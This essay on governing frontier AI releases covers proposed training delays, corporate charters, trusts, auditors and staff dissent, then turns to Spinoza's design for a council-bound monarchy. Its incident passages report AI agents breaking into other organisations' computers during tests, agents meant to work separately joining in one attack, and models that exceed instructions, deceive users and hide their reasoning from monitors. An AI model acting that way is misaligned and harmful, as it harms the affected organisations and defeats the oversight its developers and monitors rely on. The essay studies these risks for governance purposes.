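The difference between the experiment and the proposed law is large. Suppose a developer trains a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it can use its newest model for capability research on 106 of those days, or 88% of the time. With a 60-day wait, the share falls to 50%, and with a 90-day wait, to 25%. The developer could still use the previous model in the meantime, so research would slow by less than the share of days lost.

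The November measures go further than Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) described that promise as a way for others to check on the company, not as a slowdown. However, Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its October prospectus.

### Who decides that a step is complete

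Anthropic sets the standard for its misuse classifiers and judges when they meet it. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed and that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that an honest developer can still get such decisions wrong if it is too optimistic.

Outsiders also struggle to verify that a company has paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The same author still believes something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Verification also matters to rivals because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay they cannot observe gives them little reason to delay too.

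Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic. Amodei promised in September that such evaluators could publish unfavourable findings, which gives them influence but no power to stop a release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that their access has so far fallen short of what was promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that required tests would restrain anyone unless failing them had consequences. Amodei's proposed law would create such consequences by letting regulators block commercial releases, training and internal use.

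### Harm before the first step

Several of the year's worst incidents happened before any customer had the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which AI systems got into other organisations' computers during tests. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents meant to work separately joined in one attack, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*.

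Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. A small trial would probably miss an accident that rare, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect it.

These incidents show that a staged release to customers can reduce only some of the danger. Suppose that a fifth of the $5bn in expected harm in the running example arises during testing and internal use. The public then bears $1bn of expected harm before the first partner signs a contract, and careful stages afterwards can reduce only the other $4bn. Developers still need to test internally, which is how OpenAI discovered the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. But they can isolate the tests better and assess the danger before starting, which Amodei's proposed law would require before training or internal use of new frontier models.

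### The chosen users and everyone else

Early access is valuable, and the developer decides who gets it. A model that finds security flaws lets its first users repair their own systems before attackers have anything comparable. The public benefits if those users maintain software that millions of people rely on. But suppose a developer gives such a model to three of a country's ten banks. When similar models spread, criminals will turn to the other seven, whose customers had no say in the choice. The three banks will also have gained a commercial advantage, and a developer may be tempted to pick partners likely to become large customers.

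Releasing a model to selected partners first can reveal faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to exceed its instructions, more reliably than it reveals misuse, because those partners are unlikely to include criminals.

The developer also has limited time for these stages. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, Anthropic's hold on Mythos from February to June lasted about as long as the typical gap. During a much longer hold, someone else might publish a comparable model that nobody could recall, as happened with GPT-2. The time is still useful if defenders spend it on repairs.

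### Costly restraint or good publicity

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that some readers of Amodei's September essay dismissed it as a marketing ploy before the stock market listing, while others thought its plan fell far short of what was necessary. The November announcements, made eleven days after the listing, drew the same suspicion about motives.

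A delay is strong evidence of sincerity only if a developer that cared solely about profit would probably not have delayed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, and that a sincere developer would announce a delay 90% of the time. If a purely commercial developer would do so only 10% of the time because delaying loses a lot of revenue, the announcement should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 90%. If a commercial developer would do so 60% of the time because delaying loses little revenue and earns good press, confidence should rise only to 60%.

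It's unclear from the share price which case applies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors had also known about the training delay since October, so the price should already have reflected it.

The Mythos hold is stronger evidence that a developer will show restraint against its commercial interest. It lasted about four months, and Amodei says it used up much of Anthropic's lead, although the expense of running the model may partly explain the hold. OpenAI also gave up something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, since Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 before the replacement was ready. However, a developer also has a selfish reason to hold back a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. Baronchelli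 compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and customers avoid such cars even if they don't care about pedestrians.

Some critics say the proposed rules would keep out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers with large legal teams would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out. Small firms would be exempt until they approached the frontier, which is when they would start to threaten the leaders. The cost of auditors, secure computing and legal advice would burden a newcomer more than Anthropic, which raised $81bn from its listing.

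Other parts of Amodei's proposal fit this explanation less well. He says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would have asked for something closer to Ball's bargain, which gives certified developers immunity from many claims. But Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, which would be easier on developers than the strict liability Weil favours. He could therefore be sincere, and his proposal could still suit Anthropic.

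Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more informative than the original six-week delay, because Anthropic would choose it after Google and OpenAI had launched new models and with public shareholders watching the cost.

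## Control inside the firm: charters, trusts, boards and auditors

A staged release protects the public only if somebody is able and willing to stop it between stages. In an ordinary company, the chief executive decides on a release, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the directors. All of them usually gain from going ahead. A check inside the firm works better if the person who can block a release won't lose their position or a fortune by doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their charters partly for this purpose.

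### Benefit corporations

Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that Delaware created in 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into the company's charter (CNA, *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*). Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity".

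In the running example, the board of a benefit corporation could weigh the $3bn that everyone else would lose against the developer's $1bn gain, then either withhold or release the model. Anthropic told investors that the law protects its directors if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all three interests, so either choice could be lawful. The benefit corporation form therefore gives legal protection to a board that withholds the model, but doesn't require a board to withhold it.

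That legal protection matters most when someone offers a lot of money to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much more for Twitter than it was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a benefit corporation doesn't have to take the highest reasonable price when it sells itself.

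Only shareholders can sue a board for neglecting the public purpose, so people whom a disaster would hurt can't sue on this ground unless they own shares. Those suing must own, alone or together, 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth $2m. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price 2% of the company cost about $30bn, but $2m bought about 24,000 shares, so the listing made a lawsuit much easier to start. Courts have decided few such cases, so the chance of winning is uncertain.

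The law also does not require an independent audit of whether a benefit corporation serves its purpose. The company sets its own standards and must report on its progress only once every two years, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. It can also reword the purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. Both phrases are broad enough to justify almost any release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic also warned investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose.

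### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI had a stronger arrangement on paper in 2023. A non-profit board controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. He was back five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff.

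The directors had the legal right to act as they did, and no shareholder could vote them out. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and the public would have been no safer, because the same people would have been building similar models for an ordinary profit-seeking firm. Microsoft could influence the outcome without a board seat because it could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to do them.

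The staff also had money at stake. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80bn, and an employee with $1m of shares could have lost most of it if the company had collapsed. Signing a letter that nearly all their colleagues had signed carried little risk.

The crisis is limited evidence about release decisions, because the board dismissed a popular chief executive without publicly tying the decision to any particular model. Holding back one model for a month would threaten the value of the staff's shares far less, and a board that tried it might well succeed. Still, the directors gave in even though they had no financial reason to. Any board that relies on its power to dismiss the chief executive has to consider whether the company would survive the dismissal.

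### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the benefit corporation that runs the business. At the time of the change, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

OpenAI's charter now goes further than the general law on benefit corporations. CNA reports that on safety and security, the board must consider only the company's mission and not the interests of shareholders. In the running example, a board that followed this rule would ignore the $1bn profit and accept a risk of up to 0.4%. This is the same limit that a public without shares would set, and it is below society's limit of 0.6%. The board might accept a slightly higher risk if it argued that profits pay for the mission.

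The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said in her October 2025 statement on the reorganisation that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. This power is easier to use than the one the directors had in 2023, because the committee can stop one model without dismissing anybody. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the company's board.

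However, most of the Foundation's other directors, including Altman, did sit on the company's board. The Foundation's directors also decide who serves on the committee, so if its members refused a launch that the company's board wanted, they would have to defend the refusal to many of the same people.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body power over its board instead of over individual releases. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is meant to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust's arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect directors. The number it could elect was to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School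 Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust could elect one of five directors in December 2023 and can now elect a majority.

The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had appointed most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. To block a launch that management and the board both wanted, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, replace enough directors, and rely on the new board to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing its risk level. On that timetable, the Trust would almost certainly act too late. The Trust is more likely to have an effect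 through the directors it chooses, who will already be in place when management brings the board a difficult decision.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could. Israel was right that the trustees can't dismiss a chief executive over a weekend, but directors chosen by the Trust can. They might then face the same revolt by staff and investors that OpenAI's board did.

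### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock, which separate voting power from ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
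| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | The remaining 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | No general vote |

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can outvote all public shareholders combined. Investors, including Google and Amazon, therefore can't force a release through a shareholder vote, though Anthropic still depends on those two companies for computing power.

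The Trust is less secure. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an earlier version of the charter, describes the size of that majority as the only new information of moderate importance in the charter. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that, under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Trust could therefore remove directors whom the founders support, but it could not count on keeping its own powers if the staff sided with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

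Anthropic's founders would lose some money by holding back a model. They own about 10% of the company, and their shares were worth nearly $150bn at the listing price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares, worth $20bn. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, he would lose about $1bn on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce his personal loss to about $200m. The pledge weakens his motive to get richer, but he would still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it would let him give more away.

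Founder control protects careless founders as much as careful ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that shareholder activists at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and that the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety. The activists wanted more caution than management did, as universal owners sometimes would, and the same could happen at Anthropic.

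The Trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules on independence. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan knows an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator approves it, but neither man made his career in AI. thezvi similarly criticizes the Trust, which he considers good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

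### Rules that a company writes for itself

Frontier developers also publish safety policies that set out in advance when they will hold back a model. Each policy names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests for them. If a model reaches the threshold on a test, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, trains it further. Writing the rule early should help, because people judge a risk more soberly before they have a finished model to release.

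The company's executives usually decide whether a model has met the rule, and the company can change the rule. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust, whose consent wasn't required.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge in its original policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its policy in 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

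A reasonable argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone loses revenue and influence but barely delays the danger if a rival is about to release an equivalent model. But the leading developers usually have similar capabilities, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead will seldom apply. The original pledge was valuable because it applied even when the race was close, which is also when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

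A promise that a company can rewrite still restrains it somewhat, because rewriting it in public is embarrassing. Suppose dropping a safety rule would cost a developer $300m in lost customers and staff. It will keep the rule when a release is worth $100m and drop it when a release is worth $1bn, so the rule will hold back minor products but not the ones that matter most. After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still withheld models later in 2026, but its restraint now depends more on what its managers think at the time.

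A company could make its rule harder to rewrite by putting it in the charter and requiring the Trust's consent to any change. Directors would probably object that they might need to correct a bad rule quickly. The company could address this by letting directors tighten the rule alone and requiring the Trust's consent only to loosen it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

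The signatories agreed to four layers of control. On 3 December they met officials to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | 31 December 2026 |
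| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by set dates, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by its date. They gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor for a job that has few established standards.

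None of the four layers has an explicit power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest because it must ensure that the company fixes any problems found, according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A determined committee could read that as authority to delay a launch until the problems were fixed, while a more compliant one could accept a promise to fix them afterwards.

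The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could ease the race between them, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm notes that the Accord leaves legislation for later, although some states are starting to regulate AI audits.

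### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Accord requires an independent auditor without saying who chooses or pays it. If the developer does both, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $10m a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If an unfavourable report would give it a 50% chance of losing the contract, issuing one would cost it $25m on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for it would have to exceed $250m to give the auditor a financial reason to be honest.

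The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

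Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the repeat checks and the bonuses. Other research suggests that who pays the auditor matters by itself. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. The study was observational, so the two groups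 of factories may have differed in other ways.

AI developers could copy much of the Gujarat design. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. But in Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney against a fixed legal limit. No comparable limit exists for most dangerous behaviour in AI, so an auditor can help its client without lying by choosing easy tests, and repeating those tests would not reveal the problem. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could punish the plants, while an auditor under the Accord reports to the company's own board.

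### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year may see only what the company has prepared. Embedded evaluators work inside the company while it trains and tests a model, so they can notice problems well before release. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators from METR and Accenture, among others, and OpenAI has promised to admit some.

Their independence varies. METR has traditionally refused payment from the developers whose models it evaluates, though it has accepted free access to models and computing. Accenture, a consulting firm, formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude, Anthropic's main line of models, to Accenture's clients. An unfavourable report from Accenture could therefore hurt its own sales.

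A developer that invited evaluators voluntarily can later narrow their access. Evaluators may therefore hesitate to publish criticism, since an evaluator who loses access can no longer warn anyone about the next model. A fixed term that neither side could cut short would reduce this fear. A rule requiring the developer to announce any reduction in access would also reduce it, because customers and regulators would then know to ask why.

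### Staff who disagree

Employees often know about a danger before directors or auditors do. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions (summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). Some of these sources thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. One worry was that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning and give misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Some staff also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

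Both companies answered that they might slow releases. Anthropic told Axios it might do so even at a commercial cost, according to Business Today. Neither announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, and the day before the report it began offering ChatGPT users a version of the related GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The staff were worried about different models, so these launches don't prove that executives ignored their concerns. Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them.

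An employee who objects alone can't stop a release, and managers can ignore or fire them. A large group can do much more, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, when about nine in ten threatened to leave. But two dozen people would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Dissenters can also leave to work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

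Anthropic's listing made thousands of its staff millionaires on paper. Once they can sell their shares, they will find it easier to resign on principle. Until then, a public protest that lowers the share price will cost them and their colleagues money, which makes it harder to recruit as many staff as swayed OpenAI's board.

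## Spinoza's king, who must hear a council before deciding

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, but too few people supported them for the dismissal to last. In *Political Treatise* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that laws restraining a king could fail in much the same way, unless people with power of their own had reasons to uphold them. He designed a monarchy in which the king must hear from a large council of citizens before deciding anything, and can choose only among the opinions the council sends him.

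Spinoza wrote the book after the political disaster of 1672, when France invaded the Dutch Republic, a mob killed Johan de Witt, who had led the republican government, and William III of Orange took over as stadholder, an almost royal office. *The Reasonable Republic* explains that Spinoza, who had supported de Witt, blamed the killing on the state's poor constitution and not on anyone's moral failings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza’s Political Philosophy* (2008) mentions one scholar's view that Spinoza designed a tolerable monarchy because he was resigned to William's party. He died in February 1677 with the book unfinished.

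### Why an absolute king is weak

Spinoza sets out the design in chapter 6, *Of Monarchy*. His aim is that the king should be most his own master when he attends most to the people's welfare (6.8). For Spinoza, people are their own masters to the extent that they can live by their own judgement without depending on others or fearing them.

By that standard, a king with unlimited power does badly. No one can govern a whole state alone, so the king turns to generals, advisers and friends, who end up ruling in his name (6.5). Spinoza calls this a hidden aristocracy, and the worst kind. The king also fears his subjects more than any foreign enemy, so he plots against the rich and the learned. He fears his own sons too if they are capable, and brings them up to be harmless. His courtiers gladly help, because an untrained heir will be easier to manage.

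Hobbes thought a king's interest already matched his people's, whereas Spinoza thought institutions had to make them match. Spinoza argues at 6.3 that a state should leave nothing affecting the general welfare entirely to one person's good faith, because nobody is always alert and even people of strong character sometimes give in when it matters most.

### The council

Every citizen belongs to a clan, a group with its own name and badge. The clans supply the council.

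| Feature | Rule | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three to five from each clan, with up to 600 clans; at least one from each is a lawyer | 6.15 |
| Selection | The king picks from each clan's list of candidates, all aged 50 or over | 6.16 |
| Term | Three to five years, with some members replaced every year; nobody can be a candidate again for at least five years | 6.15 and 6.16 |
| Duty to hear | The king may not decide any matter before hearing the council | 6.17 |
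| Access | Petitions, letters and foreign envoys reach the king only through the council | 6.19 |
| Meetings | At least four times a year; 50 or more members meet daily in between, but can't take up new matters | 6.24 |
| Votes | One for each clan; an opinion with fewer than 100 votes is void | 6.25 |

With 600 clans and five councillors from each, the council would have 3,000 members. In Jonathan Bennett's modern version of 6.15, each clan's group supplies only one member, so the council would have 600. Each clan has one vote in both versions.

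At 6.19 Spinoza compares the king to a mind and the council to its senses. This arrangement stops courtiers from controlling what the king hears, but gives that control to the council. The king is protected because hundreds of clans would have to agree to mislead him.

### How an opinion reaches the king

Before a session, a few of the lawyers bring the king petitions and news and ask what he wants the council to discuss. If the matter is important, the council adjourns so that each clan's members can debate it among themselves and consult former councillors. A clan whose members can't agree loses its vote. The others present their opinions, and the council may adjourn once more before the final vote.

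The lawyers then take every opinion with at least 100 votes to the king and explain the arguments for each, without saying which clans supported it. The king makes his choice and announces it in front of the whole council.

Suppose 600 clans vote on a quarrel with a neighbouring state. Negotiation gets 340 votes, an embargo gets 170 and war gets 90. The king may choose the embargo, although most clans prefer to negotiate, but war has too few votes for him to choose it. If the embargo's supporters had voted for negotiation instead, he could only have chosen negotiation. The council therefore sets the king's options rather than just advising him, but he doesn't need its majority to agree with him.

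In 7.5, Spinoza defends the 100-vote threshold as a way to stop the king from always favouring small cities. He expects the names of an opinion's supporters to leak, and thinks the large cities will defend the rule with all their might. He doesn't say what happens if the council splits so many ways that no opinion gets 100 votes.

### Why the councillors should want peace

Spinoza doesn't expect councillors to be unselfish. He arranges property and military service so that a selfish councillor will usually vote for peace.

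Under 6.12 the state owns all the land and, if possible, the houses, and rents them to citizens, who pay no other tax in peacetime. At 7.8 Spinoza argues that war will therefore threaten everyone about equally, since nobody owns an estate to fall back on. People will have to live by trade or by lending money, and he would forbid loans to non-residents, as Athens once did. Each citizen's business will then depend on his neighbours'.

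The army consists only of citizens, and none is exempt. They get no pay in peacetime, and in wartime only those who live by daily labour are paid. A councillor who votes for war is therefore voting to pay new taxes, risk his property and send his sons and relatives to fight. Spinoza writes at 7.7 that the soldiers will bring home nothing but "unpaid-for scars".

This scheme has a gap. Officers may keep what they take from the enemy, and under 6.10 the wartime commander of each clan's militia must be a present or former councillor. With 600 clans, up to 600 of the people best placed to argue for a war could hope to profit from it. Spinoza limits each command to a year and forbids reappointment, but he does this to stop generals from seizing power.

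### Short terms and expensive bribes

Chapter 7, *Of Monarchy (Continuation)*, defends the design. Spinoza argues at 7.13 that councillors with seats for life would no longer fear their successors and would do as they liked. Other citizens, with little hope of a seat, would come to hate them. An ambitious king would welcome this, because hated councillors would cling to him for protection.

Short terms also give the council defenders, because nearly every man who bears arms can hope to sit on it one day. Spinoza therefore expects them all to resist any attempt to shrink it (7.10). A king also couldn't shrink it quietly, because removing one seat from every clan would cut at least a fifth of the council at once.

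Spinoza says at 7.9 that nobody will even think of bribing such a large council, since an opinion with fewer than 100 votes is void. A briber would need 500 people if he had to win over all five members of each clan, or 300 if three members could decide a clan's vote.

Blocking an opinion could be much cheaper. If one stubborn member can prevent a clan from agreeing, and the clan then loses its vote, 51 bribes would reduce an opinion's support from 150 votes to 99. Spinoza overlooks this, but a few sections later, at 7.13, he admits that five years may be long enough to corrupt a very large part of the council with bribes or favours. He therefore suggests replacing two of each clan's five members in most years.

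### The argument of chapter 7

| Section | Step |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A state can make some laws so firm that even the king can't repeal them. |
| 7.2 | Laws are weak on their own, so people must have motives to defend them. |
| 7.3 | One person can't examine everything, so the king needs advisers. |
| 7.4 | People seek their own advantage and support others only when it helps themselves, so the advisers must be people who gain from general peace. |
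| 7.5 | So many advisers will think of every useful opinion, so the king need only choose among theirs. |
| 7.11 | The king will choose the opinion with the most votes, or try to reconcile the leading ones, because he needs the armed citizens on his side. |
| 7.14 | The king will be safer too, because a large council of equals with short terms can't easily plot against him. |

Spinoza concludes from these steps, at 7.31, that a people can keep ample freedom under a king, provided that the king's power depends on theirs and on their willingness to defend it.

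At 7.4, Spinoza expects readers to object that so large a council will contain many simple people. He answers that anyone who has run his own business for decades is shrewd about it, and can advise on it if he has time to think. He adds that small councils are no better, because each member wants dull colleagues who will hang on his words. This is a good defence of ordinary councillors' competence, but Spinoza claims only that the opinion with the most votes will serve most of the citizens, and a policy that does so can still ruin the rest.

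Spinoza's weakest claim, at 7.5, is that the council will think of everything useful. Three thousand men over 50 who live by similar trades can easily share a blind spot. The threshold makes this worse, because a warning that persuades only 60 clans will never reach the king. Spinoza can't consistently make this claim and also say that the king loses nothing when the council discards the less popular opinions.

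### Ulysses and the mast

Spinoza has to explain how ministers can disobey a king who is the source of all law. At 7.1 he recalls that Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. When Ulysses heard it, he ordered the crew to untie him and threatened them, but they refused. Spinoza argues that they were still obeying Ulysses because they were carrying out his earlier order, and Ulysses thanked them afterwards.

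The state's fundamental laws are likewise the king's lasting decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are obeying him. Although every law is the king's will, he can also will things that are not law.

This applies only to orders that break the fundamental laws. Under 6.39, ordinary citizens must obey the king's other commands even if they think them absurd. Somebody therefore has to decide whether an order is merely foolish or also unlawful, and 6.17 makes the council the defender of the fundamental laws.

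Comparing the king's ministers to Ulysses' crew makes the ministers seem more reliable than they are. In Homer's story the crew had wax in their ears, so the song didn't tempt them. A minister hears the same flattery and promises as his king, and may gain from the order he ought to refuse. Ulysses also chose to be tied up, and only for a short stretch of a voyage, while a king's heir inherits limits he never chose. Spinoza answers at 7.25 that the people's original choice of a king should last for ever if possible, so an heir takes the throne on their terms. That gives the heir a duty to accept the limits but no motive to do so, and Spinoza himself argues at 7.2 that people don't keep duties they have no motive to keep.

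### A king who picks his friends

The king appoints every councillor. He must choose someone from each clan's list and can't appoint anyone he pays from his own purse, but he is otherwise free to choose. Councillors serve five-year terms, so within five years he will have chosen the whole council.

Suppose a clan's list has 20 names, and one candidate in ten would put the king's wishes before the clan's interests. The chance that the list contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so a patient king could find one in most clans.

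The king could get his preferred policy without a majority. If his friends carried 100 of the 600 clans, that policy would be among the opinions that reach him, and he could choose it. So the same threshold that makes bribery expensive for outsiders requires the king to win only a sixth of the votes. His friends would still pay the war taxes and send their sons to fight, which should make some of them hesitate. But a royal favour could easily be worth more to a councillor than his family's share of a tax.

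Choosing councillors from the lists by lot would have removed the problem. Spinoza knew of the method, because at 7.30 he describes a council in Aragon, Spain, whose members were chosen by lot. He doesn't explain why he left the choice to the king.

### A war that pays

Spinoza's councillors prefer peace because war costs them more than it brings in. War against a weak and rich neighbour could still be profitable for them. Under section 6.35, the state may not keep captured cities under a garrison, but it may sell them back to the enemy. If that seems too dangerous, it must destroy the cities and move their inhabitants elsewhere.

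Suppose a war would cost the citizens 10 million guilders in taxes and losses, and the neighbour would pay 30 million to recover its cities. If the clans shared the 20 million profit, each would gain, and the council might vote for war unanimously. A king who thought the war wrong could not then choose peace, because no councillor would have recommended it. This could happen even though the councillors' interests matched the citizens' perfectly, because all the victims would live abroad.

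According to the same section, a state may make war only for the sake of peace, which should rule out a war for ransom. But the council is the body that defends the fundamental laws, and it would profit from interpreting this law loosely.

### People without a clan

Some people inside the state would suffer from a bad decision but are left off the clans' rolls, which under 6.11 exclude people disgraced by crime, people who can't speak, the insane and servants. Chapter 6 doesn't discuss whether women belong on the rolls, but men join when they are old enough to bear arms. In the unfinished chapter on democracy, Spinoza excludes women, servants, children and foreigners from political life. *The Reasonable Republic* points out that most republican writers before him and in his time also excluded women. But his exclusions fit badly with his claim at 7.27 that everyone shares a common nature.

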